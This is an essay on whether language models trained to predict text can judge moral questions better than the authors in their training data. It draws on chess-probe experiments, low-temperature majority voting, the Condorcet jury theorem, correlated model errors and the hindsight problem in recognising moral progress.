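Chess is a convenient place to test whether models infer things about authors, because players have numerical ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Karvonen also compared 100 of its games with the training data, and none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just repeating memorized games.

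Karvonen used linear probes to find out what the models had learned. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a text. The probe is too simple to compute the state of a chess board on its own, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already computed it. Using the larger model's activations, the probe identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

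Karvonen used another probe to distinguish players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on a copy of the model with random weights. Even an untrained network evidently carries some information about skill, so the gain from training is the difference of about 21 percentage points. Ratings never appeared in the training text. The model learned to represent skill because doing so helped it predict moves.

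Karvonen then changed the representation. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and called the result a skill vector. Adding it to the model's activations during play should make the model behave as if strong players were playing, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish on its weakest setting, which has a rating of about 1,300. In half of the conditions, the models started playing after 20 random moves. The table gives the models' scores, with a draw counting as half a win.

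| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's score fell from about 70% to 17%. Karvonen's explanation is that only bad players could have produced such a game, so the model predicted bad moves. Two results favour this over the explanation that such positions were missing from the model's training data. The skill vector recovered about half of the loss without teaching the model any chess, and the probe classed 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as games between weak players.

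If this is right, the context made the model play considerably worse than it could, as we would expect if models infer authors from context. The skill probe was most accurate at the model's last layer, while the board probe was most accurate at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the state of the board and a range of possible moves, and that its estimate of skill then influences which move it picks. If this hypothesis is correct, good moves are available inside the model even when it is predicting a poor player's moves.

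The results give much weaker support to Sutskever's claim about surpassing people. On a normal board, adding the skill vector improved the larger model's score by only 2.7 points. The average player in the training games had a rating of about 1,690, which Karvonen thinks was already above the model's ability. That would have left little hidden skill for the vector to bring out. The experiment shows a model recovering ability it already had and doesn't test whether a model can extrapolate beyond the best players in its training data.

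Moral writing also has no equivalent of the chess ratings that made the experiment possible. Those ratings track skill because bad moves lose games, whereas a bad moral argument can still win an election. Karvonen himself cautions that chess is a well-defined game without the ambiguity of natural language.

### Political identity in the prompt

Probes similar to the board probe exist for moral content. Psychologists who use moral foundations theory sort moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes could read these foundations from models' activations, mostly in the middle layers. It also calls the representations brittle and notes gaps between models' stated abstract principles and their judgments of particular cases. These probes detect which moral concerns a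 text raises. Repeating the skill experiment would require ratings of several thousand authors' moral judgment, and it's not obvious who should do the rating.

The closest early test on moral writing varied political identity instead of author quality. American liberals tend to appeal mainly to the moral foundations of care and fairness, while conservatives spread their appeals more evenly and use loyalty, authority and sanctity more than liberals do. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) tested whether models reproduce this difference when a prompt states a political identity. He built four prompts from each of 3,000 short scenarios, such as a person's action in an everyday situation, by giving the identity as liberal or conservative and asking why the action was moral or immoral. He gave all the prompts to the largest model he could run from each of several families, and used three published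 dictionaries to count words associated with each foundation in the answers.

The answers mostly shifted as the psychology predicts. Four models, five foundations and three dictionaries gave 60 comparisons between the liberal and conservative prompts. The difference went the expected way in 49 of them, and in the other 11 it was smaller than one percentage point.

Three of the four models were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further on example answers or human preferences. The fourth, Meta's OPT-30B, was trained only on prediction but showed the same pattern, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. Larger OPT models also tended to show a stronger effect (the correlation with size was 0.69), but there were only five of them, and the 13-billion-parameter model did worse on care and fairness than one half its size.

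Simmons cautions that counting words can't detect a subtle moral point and that he chose the prompt wordings himself. In a separate test, one GPT-3.5 model's use of the foundations differed from the human consensus more than individual people's did, so the models imitated people only roughly. The prompts also told the model which verdict to defend, so the experiment could show what reasons it gave but not whether its verdicts changed.

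The finding still counts against one version of the typical-opinion position. If a model had learned one blended moral outlook, a single word in the prompt should have made little difference to the reasons it gave. OPT-30B seems to have learned at least two outlooks and kept them separate. But the liberal and conservative outlooks are both common, and a model that can switch between them has only learned who holds which views. That is far from learning whose moral reasoning is good, so "mimicry" is a fair name for the phenomenon.

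The prompts in that study named the identity, so the models didn't have to infer it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) examined subtler signals in newer models. Changing only a contested term, such as "estate tax" to "death tax", reversed which side of an issue the model supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons for models with published weights, and in 4.2% for three closed commercial models. A stated ideology moved the models' positions more than any other fact about the user, and much more than race, gender, age or education.

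In the terms of the earlier calculation, a stated ideology is a strong feature and age is a weak one. The results could come from a model that infers a writer's outlook from vocabulary and continues accordingly, or from one that agrees with whoever is asking. Post-training on human approval could strengthen the second habit. Simmons separates the two because the first model reproduces a type of author, while the second responds to the reader. A cleaner test would have a base model continue a document with no user in it.

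### What the loss rewards and what a model learns

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that predicting the internet doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but he objected to one step in the argument. Yudkowsky had written that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" and called this a naked mathematical truth. Kulveit thought the comparison was mostly "a type error". He argued that human brains also predict signals from the senses, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting all text perfectly. Neither people nor models come close to perfect prediction, so we learn little about either from how hard it would be. He preferred to compare how each system is built and what resources it has.

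Kulveit objected that an incentive to predict something doesn't imply the ability to do it. People have an excellent incentive to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, but it hasn't helped them. Yudkowsky replied that his post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, was only rebutting the claim that a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to become smarter than the text. Kulveit accepted the rebuttal but still thought the inference from incentive to ability was invalid. A later reviewer defended the post on the narrower grounds that its argument only requires the loss to keep rewarding improvement at around human ability, which its examples show. This narrower claim seems correct, but it doesn't establish how capable any particular model will become.

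Perfect prediction can be much harder than fairly good prediction. Christiano gives the example of a game of rock paper scissors in which the opponent sends each move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but a player who ignores the messages and picks at random still wins a third of the games. Similarly, a model could predict most writing about marriage in 1870 quite well without being able to follow Mill's arguments.

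Kulveit also questioned the contrast between predicting errors and making them. For a system with limited resources, the simplest way to predict someone's systematic mistake is often to run the process that produced it. A model might therefore predict a prejudiced writer by reasoning as a prejudiced person does, without having any more accurate judgment of its own. Karvonen's experiment gives some evidence against this for chess, since the model that predicted bad moves after a random start played much better once its estimate of skill went up. It is unclear whether moral prejudice works the same way.

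*The Limit of Language Models* defends janus's claim but notes that an upper bound can exist in principle without being reached in practice, and that the diversity of the training data will limit what a model attains. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* points out that even a perfect reasoner could learn only so much from text, because many different hypotheses about human minds fit the same writing, and a model that only reads can't run an experiment to choose between them. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, compare the problem to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In their version, a model trained on text is like someone in a second cave who can only hear the prisoners talk.

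The weakest part of the case is therefore Sutskever's claim about a hypothetical wise person. Predicting somebody unlike anyone in the data is an extremely demanding generalisation, and in November 2025 Sutskever said that models generalise much worse than people do. That remark described the models of the time, whereas his 2023 claim was about a model that is smart enough, so the two are consistent, but the 2023 claim has not been demonstrated. The more modest claim, that models learn to represent the different kinds of author in their data, has much better support.

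A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers were adding so much other training to prediction. The question still matters for moral judgment, because reward training multiplies the probabilities that prediction training produces. Reward training can therefore do little for a careful answer whose probability is close to zero.

### Insight that stays inside the model

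A model can represent an insightful author without writing like one. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* supposes that a model has worked out how to make advanced AI safe, and that a user types "The solution to alignment is:". The model has also learned that people often describe the problem as unsolved. Continuing with the real solution would be a prediction error, so the model would write that experts disagree.

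A user might try to get round this by writing that the year is 2050 and that the following text comes from a textbook explaining the solution. According to the essay, such a sentence would appear on today's internet mostly in discussions of how to prompt language models and on very strange forums, and neither contains the solution. The same problem affects moral questions. Typing "The following is the correct moral view of abortion" probably does not lead the model to predict what a careful author would write. Careful moral writers seldom introduce their views that way, so in the earlier calculation the phrase may lower the odds of a careful author.

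The essay also speculates that a moderately good model might overgeneralise from careful authors, much as children learning English say "goed" because they apply a rule more widely than adults do. The model might then produce arguments better than any in its data, but lose this ability as it learned more exactly what people write. If this happened in ethics, better prediction would make a model's moral judgment worse, whereas Yudkowsky's argument gives reason to hope for the opposite.

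These points limit what a user gets by default, but they don't count against the claim that good prediction requires modelling the best authors. With no clues about the author, the careful reasoner still accounts for at most 5% of the answers. A short question in the style of an internet forum may lower that share, much as the 20 random moves made the chess model play worse.

*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* concludes that a user would have to put a great deal of information into the prompt to draw out hidden knowledge, perhaps nearly enough to derive the answer without the model. This holds for answers that nobody in the data would give, but it is too pessimistic about answers that a few authors did give. One bit of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking out one kind of author in twenty takes about 4.3 bits, and one in 1,000 takes about 10.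 A single feature that is ten times likelier in careful prose supplies about 3.3 bits. Spelling out a careful argument of 300 words takes more than a thousand bits, at the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter of English. If the training text contains an author like Mill, the prompt only has to identify that kind of author. Otherwise, the user has to rely on the extrapolation that Sutskever described.

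## The case that a pooled judgment beats the judges

A model might do better than the people who wrote its training text even if it can't pick out the wise ones or extrapolate to a wiser one. When people make different mistakes, the answer most of them give can be right more often than any one of them is. When Galton pooled a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight, for example, the result was close to the true weight. People who hold this middle position accept that a predictor sampled at temperature 1 does only as well as its sources do on average. But they argue that a low temperature can make it better than the best source, because it removes mistakes that only a few authors make. Mistakes that most authors share remain.

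### How a low temperature counts votes

Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for a model that outscores every author of its training data. If R is the score on some agreed standard, and there are k authors, the condition is

R(model) > max(R₁, …, Rₖ)

By their Proposition 2, a low temperature achieves this exactly when the model's most likely answers, taken together, outscore the best author.

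As in the hens example, a low temperature widens the lead of the most likely answer. If one verdict is 1.5 times as likely as its opposite at temperature 1, it becomes 1.5^(1/τ) times as likely at temperature τ, which is about 58 times at 0.1. A perfect predictor gives each verdict a probability equal to its share of the text, so at temperatures near 0 the result is a majority vote among the writers, weighted by how much each of them wrote.

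Proposition 3 covers a single author who usually knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. For example, a magistrate who reasons correctly in 60% of her cases and tosses a coin in the rest would give the right verdict 80% of the time. A model trained only on her verdicts that predicts her perfectly would also be right 80% of the time at temperature 1, but near temperature 0 it would be right every time.

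Proposition 4 covers authors who each know one subject and guess about the others. The nurse and the farmer from the earlier example nearly fit this description if both now answer questions on both subjects. On any question, one of them is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, so 70% of the answers in the text are right. Each of them also scores 70% overall. A model sampled near temperature 0 answers every question correctly.

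These results are surprisingly good because both propositions assume that wrong answers are random mistakes, so an author who faced the same question again might well get it right. Moral opinions are usually more stable than that, and someone who thinks it is fine to eat meat will probably still think so tomorrow.

The three authors are right 50%, 60% and 90% of the time. If their errors are slips, the right answer has a probability of 67% on every question, and the model near temperature 0 scores 100%. If each author instead has a fixed opinion on every question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 75% of questions, which beats the average author but falls well short of the best one. With fixed opinions, a vote needs many more judges before it can beat a good one.

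### Chess players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, as Karvonen did for inferred skill, but they capped the skill of the players in the training data. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict game records from Lichess, whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or the players' ratings.

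Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels, and the researchers repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper also gives a figure nearer 1450 for the weaker players' model. A player rated 1450 should take about 93% of the points against one rated 1000, so this is a large gain for a model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below. The models beat their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

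The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from, using 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players had played at temperature 0.001. They compared each move with 100 moves that the same model would have made at temperature 1.

| Share of moves, as ranked by Stockfish | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The best move | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| One of the best three | 44.0% | 54.3% |
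| One of the best five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

On average the low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position, but the gains were uneven and in some positions exceeded five points. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players play reasonably for a while and then lose by blundering at a critical moment. If different players blunder differently, no single blunder collects many votes and the sound move gets the most.

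The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its data. In positions that had come up more than 100 times, they found that players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. In their words, a player rated 1000 "can be thought of as a noisy 1500 rated player", but a player rated 1500 is not a noisy 2000. Presumably, players at 1500 lose mostly because none of them understand certain things about chess, and a vote among them can't correct for that.

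This explanation is plausible but not the only one. A model with 50 million parameters may be unable to play much above 1500, whatever games it learns from. Karvonen suspected a similar limit in his own model of the same size. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues say that the effect is "just denoising of errors" and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. For moral judgments, a low temperature could produce a judge with fewer lapses than any author, but not one with a new argument.

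There is also some evidence from ordinary language. Lower sampling temperatures improved the answers of several pretrained models, from 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on a reading comprehension test. But the answers appear in a Wikipedia passage given to the model, and the test doesn't show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text.

In prose, a low temperature also favours the most likely next word, which may not express the most common opinion. Suppose 30% of writers would next call a practice "acceptable", 25% "wrong", 25% "cruel" and 20% "indefensible". Seventy per cent condemn it, but near temperature 0 the model writes "acceptable" because that is the most likely single word. Sampling many answers and counting how many approve and how many condemn would avoid this problem.

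### A hundred and one judges

The mathematics of voting on the truth goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The theorem states that the probability of a correct majority rises toward 1 as the group grows.

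With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But when each judge is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single judge. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | 60% on four questions in five, 40% on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
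| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 59% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

A moral blind spot belongs in the 40% column, or a much lower one, because a randomly chosen author is more likely to be wrong about it than right. Suppose that one author in ten in 1870 rejected a husband's authority over his wife. A perfect predictor would produce that objection in one answer in ten at temperature 1, and in about one in 3.5 billion at 0.1. Pooling therefore makes a common error look unanimous, even though a visible minority rejected it.

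The last column of the table is probably closest to real moral opinion, in which people are more often right than wrong but have blind spots on particular questions. If we applied Condorcet's theorem knowing only that the average judge was right 56% of the time, we would expect 1,001 judges to be right more than 99.9% of the time. They are right 80% of the time, and adding a million more would not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who complain that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption, proved a general version of this and concluded that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a very large crowd's accuracy in this version is limited by how often the evidence and influences common to all its members point the right way.

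A crowd that is right 80% of the time does much better than the typical judge, who is right 56% of the time, which makes the middle position attractive. But the crowd does worse than a single judge who is right 85% of the time, and its votes don't reveal which 20% of the questions it gets wrong. The political philosophers Robert Goodin and David Estlund note that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the theorem implies that the average voter's chance of being right is either 0.60 or 0.40, and the vote doesn't settle which. Similarly, the 70 approving verdicts in the 100 passages about hens are what we would expect from authors who are either 70% or 30% reliable on the subject.

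Talat and colleagues objected to treating moral opinions as estimates, since nobody can measure the answer to a moral question the way they can weigh an ox. The theorem does need a correct answer, but according to the encyclopedia, that answer only has to exist independently of the vote. A constructivist, who thinks that people make moral truths, can use the theorem as long as those truths were made before the vote. Any of the yardsticks described earlier would do for scoring a model.

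In *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, Schamberger (2021) doubts that, if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, the average voter has a better than even chance of being right about them. If convention or the majority decides what is right, he argues, we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. His doubt about voters' moral knowledge seems too strong as a general claim, because people reliably know that it is wrong to torture a cat. But he may well be right about the contested questions on which one would want a model's advice.

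### Which moral errors cancel

Many ordinary moral mistakes differ from person to person. One person judges in haste and overlooks that the accused had been ill, while another is angry that day. These mistakes resemble the magistrate's coin tosses, and a vote should cancel out most of them.

In a pool of written judgments, opposed interests offset each other only if both sides write in similar numbers. Suppose 101 people vote on an eviction rule that benefits landlords but should be rejected. If 20 landlords all vote for it and 20 tenants all vote against it, the other 61 voters decide the result. If each of those 61 independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 94% of the time. With 20 more landlords in place of the tenants, the majority is almost never right.

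As a rough guide, pooling should help where people on each side of a question write, as tenants and landlords do, or employers and workers, or the young and the old. Hens and people who haven't been born don't write. Nearly every author in the training text shares a bias in favour of people who are alive and literate, so a vote among them won't remove it.

There is evidence that pooling works for judgments of fact. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, Cameron Martel and colleagues wrote that politically balanced crowds of laypeople can identify low-quality news sources nearly as accurately as professional fact-checkers. That accuracy comes from the balance. In *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, which reports two studies with 602 people making numerical judgments, pairs of unrelated people were more accurate than pairs of identical twins,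 presumably because the twins shared more of their errors.

Pooling judgments helps less when the judges' errors are correlated. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the group is worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges, which never exceeds 1/c. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors. At 0.1, a million people are worth about ten independent judges, and at 0.3 about three. The formula was made for averages, so it is only a guide to votes, and moral errors may not correlate as forecasting errors do. I would guess they correlate more, since moral writers read the same scriptures, statutes and newspapers and quote one another.

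Agreement is good evidence when judges are independent and unbiased, as Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) argue from simulations in *How wise is the crowd*. Without independence, it can mislead badly. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. Complete agreement should therefore be fairly unusual, even among very good judges. When a panel agrees completely, the question may be easy or the members may share an error, and the votes look the same in both cases.

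### Pools of models

Since 2025 several research groups have asked whether pooling the answers of different language models improves those answers. Each model already combines the writing of many authors, and the models have learned from much of the same text, so the answers of five models are likely to be less independent than those of five separate crowds.

Different models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the average correlation between three leading models' forecasting errors at 0.77,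 which by the formula above makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

A vote among such models can do worse than the best of them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded some correct answers. Pooling did help in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty* (Kostina et al., 2026), where models ranked the values that people expressed in ethnographic material. Combining three models improved the rankings by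 8 to 10 points on two measures. But that gain is over the average single model, which is easier to beat than the best one, and working out what people value is a different task from working out what is right.

Work on moral judgment itself mostly lacks a standard for deciding whether a pooled judgment is better. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined several models' ratings of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit, giving more weight to models whose ratings were more reliable. Their method estimates reliability from the models' own ratings, so a model that was right when all the others were wrong would probably have lost influence. They say they aim for coherence rather than correctness, so their results can't show that the pooled judgment was better than the individual models' judgments.

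In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues did use an outside benchmark, the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. Five models voted on 1,000 dilemmas and then debated the ones on which they disagreed. The pooled first votes differed from human preferences by 0.209 on average, and the verdicts after debate by 0.315, where 0 is a perfect match. Debate had pushed the models towards simple rules such as always saving humans over animals. One of the five, a Qwen model, scored 0.111 on its own before debate, so even the pooled first votes did worse than the best single model. However, the goal under the middle position is to improve on human preferences, so a panel with excellent moral judgment might also have scored badly.

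Averaging can also produce a moral outlook that no model has. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) describes a test in which five models chose between pairs of moral principles, with the severity of the cases and the order of the options varied. After the researchers averaged the 12 results for each pair, four of the five models appeared to rank the principles consistently and in much the same order. These averaged rankings did not match any of the choices the models had made before averaging, though such a consensus could easily be mistaken for wisdom.

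In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to answer alone and to discuss in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit more people, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in a group. Human groups shift the same way, though the researchers think the mechanism differs. A utilitarian could see the group's judgment as better than the individual models' judgments, while a Kantian would say that the discussion had led the models to a wrong answer.

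## Whether a model can tell the better moral view from the common one

On all three positions, prediction training teaches a model which moral views are common and what sort of person tends to hold each one. The positions differ on whether it also teaches the model which views are better. A prompt can only draw on distinctions the model has learned, so if nothing in the training text distinguishes wise authors from merely confident ones, no prompt will get the model to tell them apart.

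Chess records show who won, but moral essays have no recorded result. A model would have to identify good authors by other signs, most likely the author's prestige, later agreement with the author's view, the quality of the argument, and the consistency of the author's judgments.

### What checkable answers do in mathematics

A model that predicts web text about mathematics well also reproduces the text's mistakes. But a computer can check a mathematical answer, and developers have used such checks to train models past the level of the text. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a base model trained further without worked examples. A training program had it write many attempts at each problem, compared the final answers with the known ones, and made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard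 competition for school pupils, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Larger models, better data and longer written reasoning have also contributed to recent gains in mathematics.

The checker matters so much because reward training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr). If a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 5, then training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 148 and raises its probability to 89%. If raters reward the verdict "acceptable" on the 100 passages about hens, the same training lowers the probability of the verdict "wrong" from 30% to 0.3%.

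In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and that successful post-training exploits this difference. It is much less clear that checking is easier in ethics, because a rater who can't see what is wrong with a practice will also fail to see what is right about an argument against it. They surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, such as a crowd's verdict or an expert's. They object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there may be no correct answer to compare with. As with Delphi, a model also loses marks when its answer is wiser than the reference answer.

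### Prestige

Text contains a lot of information about prestige, such as authors' titles, university posts and publishers, and whether other authors quote them respectfully. A good predictor will learn this because it helps to predict both what eminent people write and how others respond.

Prestige is associated with some things that help moral judgment, such as education and time to think. Mill was a famous philosopher and former member of Parliament when he published *The Subjection of Women*. But James Fitzjames Stephen, an eminent lawyer who later became a High Court judge, wrote in 1873 that he disagreed with the book from its first sentence to its last. Galton, who pooled the guesses about the ox, also coined the word "eugenics" and received a knighthood. Aristotle, who has probably had more prestige than any other philosopher, argued that some people are slaves by nature.

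By the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a feature helps identify the authors one wants to find only if it is more common among them than among the others. If one in ten of the people who defended a husband's authority was eminent, and so was one in ten of those who attacked it, learning that an author was eminent would not change the odds that the author had attacked it.

Eminent people also have more to lose by publishing unpopular moral views. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing against punishing sex between men. He didn't publish it, and it first appeared in print in 1978. A model trained on everything printed in Bentham's lifetime could have learned to imitate his prose closely, but this essay would not have been in its training data.

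### The hindsight problem

In 1738, the Quaker Benjamin Lay brought a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice to a meeting of Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. He denounced slave-keeping and ran a sword through the book, splashing the people nearby with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. Writers now admire him, and a model trained on modern text would probably give a good answer if asked what a wise Pennsylvanian of 1738 would have thought about slavery.

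A model trained on modern text would learn which authors of 1738 were right about slavery because later generations settled the question and wrote about it at length. There is no similar body of text on errors that most people still share. Benjamin Lay, who condemned slavery in 1738, also refused to eat meat, and modern accounts of his life tend to treat this as an eccentricity. If he was right about that too, there is still little text from which a model could learn it.

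Because of this hindsight problem, "wise" in a prompt may select whoever people currently think is wise. A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 90 out of 100 thinkers hold the common view on some question and the other 10 hold a minority view that happens to be right. Suppose also that other writers describe a thinker as wise 40% of the time when they agree with him and 10% of the time when they don't.

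| Writers who decide whom to call wise | Common-view thinkers called wise | Minority thinkers called wise | Minority thinkers' share of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% hold the common view | 37% | 13% | 3.8% |
| 1% still hold it, after opinion has changed | 10.3% | 39.7% | 30% |

Without any label, the minority makes up 10% of the thinkers. While the error is still common, asking for a wise thinker lowers the minority's share to about 4%. Once opinion has changed, the same request about the same thinkers raises it to 30%. Prompting for wisdom would therefore seem to work very well on every question that history has settled, but would make answers worse on the questions where we most need help.

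The calculation assumes that writers call people wise based only on whether they agree with them. Real people sometimes admire an opponent's reasoning, but the minority thinkers would have to be called wise about 2.8 times as often for their reasoning alone before asking for wisdom broke even. The same worry applies to the imaginary person of great insight whom Sutskever proposed asking about, since a model would have to learn what insight looks like from the people whom writers described as insightful.

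Testing models on slavery or women's rights therefore gives little evidence of whether they can find errors in present moral views, unless their training data excludes modern views on these issues. Models trained only on old text now exist, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) mentions some with a cut-off of 1930.

### Whether moral change follows a pattern

A model might get around the hindsight problem by learning from old disputes. Writers have already labelled the winners and losers of many, including those over slavery, judicial torture, votes for women and the punishment of homosexuality. The model might find what the vindicated dissenters had in common, for instance that they often asked people to extend concern to a group they had ignored, and then look for the same features in today's minority views.

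The pattern has exceptions. Many campaigners for women's votes in the United States also campaigned against alcohol, and the country adopted Prohibition in 1919 but repealed it in 1933. Eugenicists also considered themselves progressive. A model that learned to back earnest reformers would have backed women's suffrage, Prohibition and eugenics.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the idea measurable in *ProgressGym*. They further trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, making two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st. They asked these models 5,104 questions about morals and world views and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers. One of their tests, PG-Predict, gives an algorithm the preferences of successive centuries' models and scores it higher the closer it ends up to the values of later centuries.

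Their simplest algorithm copies the current century's preferences, while others extrapolate from past centuries. The extrapolating algorithms record each century's preference between two possible answers as +1 or −1, and the first-order method extends the straight line through the last two values. If the 18th century's model gives −1 and the 19th's gives +1, the forecast is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, which the method treats as a strong preference for the new view. If both centuries give −1, the forecast is −1. Because preferences are recorded only as +1 or −1, the method can't forecast a change that hasn't started, though it can exaggerate one that has already happened.

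The second-order method can forecast that a society will return to a view it has rejected. By the formula that Qiu and colleagues prove, the method fits a curve to the last three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead. Suppose a society accepted slavery in the 18th century (−1) and rejected it in the 19th and 20th (+1 each). Applied literally, the method gives −5 for the 22nd century, which means enthusiastic acceptance. Such odd results may partly cancel out because the method trains on thousands of answers together, but its forecasts are still based on trends in views rather than the reasons those views changed.

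The results were mixed. With direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training on preferences, copying the current century scored 31.7 out of a possible 45 on PG-Predict, and the best second-order method scored 30.1. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the second-order method scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. The first-order method never had the highest score. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

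The models of past centuries are also doubtful stand-ins for the people of those centuries. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before any medieval writing, and the researchers used another modern model to clean up the old texts and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model answered that kings in many monarchies are often considered God's appointees, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a person living under a medieval king. The researchers acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

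Qiu and colleagues note that new concepts seem to have driven much past moral progress, and these are far harder to extrapolate than the strengthening or weakening of existing ideas. They also chose not to assume any direction of progress, so PG-Predict scores how closely an algorithm predicts what people thought later. A higher score reflects moral improvement only if later views are better, and the popularity of eugenics shows that they sometimes aren't.

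### Judging the argument apart from the verdict

Another reply to the hindsight problem is that we can often judge how well somebody argues without first knowing who was right. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away were suffering from a disease, which he called drapetomania. A careful reader could have seen the flaw at the time. Cartwright had overlooked the obvious explanation, that slaves wanted to be free, and he wouldn't have called it a disease if a white prisoner had escaped from pirates.

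A reader can inspect several parts of a moral argument in this way, by asking whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the factual claims are true, and whether the author answers the best objection and applies his principle to himself. Training text teaches these skills, mostly through subjects such as law, science and mathematics, where errors come to light more often. A model could then apply them to moral writing. This is the best reason to think a model could prefer the five careful passages about hens to the 70 approving ones even if nobody had labelled them.

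Some writing records who argued better. Markers grade student essays, and appeal judges explain what a lower court got wrong. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and give an award to a reply that changes it. But an award shows only that an argument persuaded one person. People are easier to persuade of things they already half believe, so arguments against a moral blind spot probably win fewer awards than they deserve.

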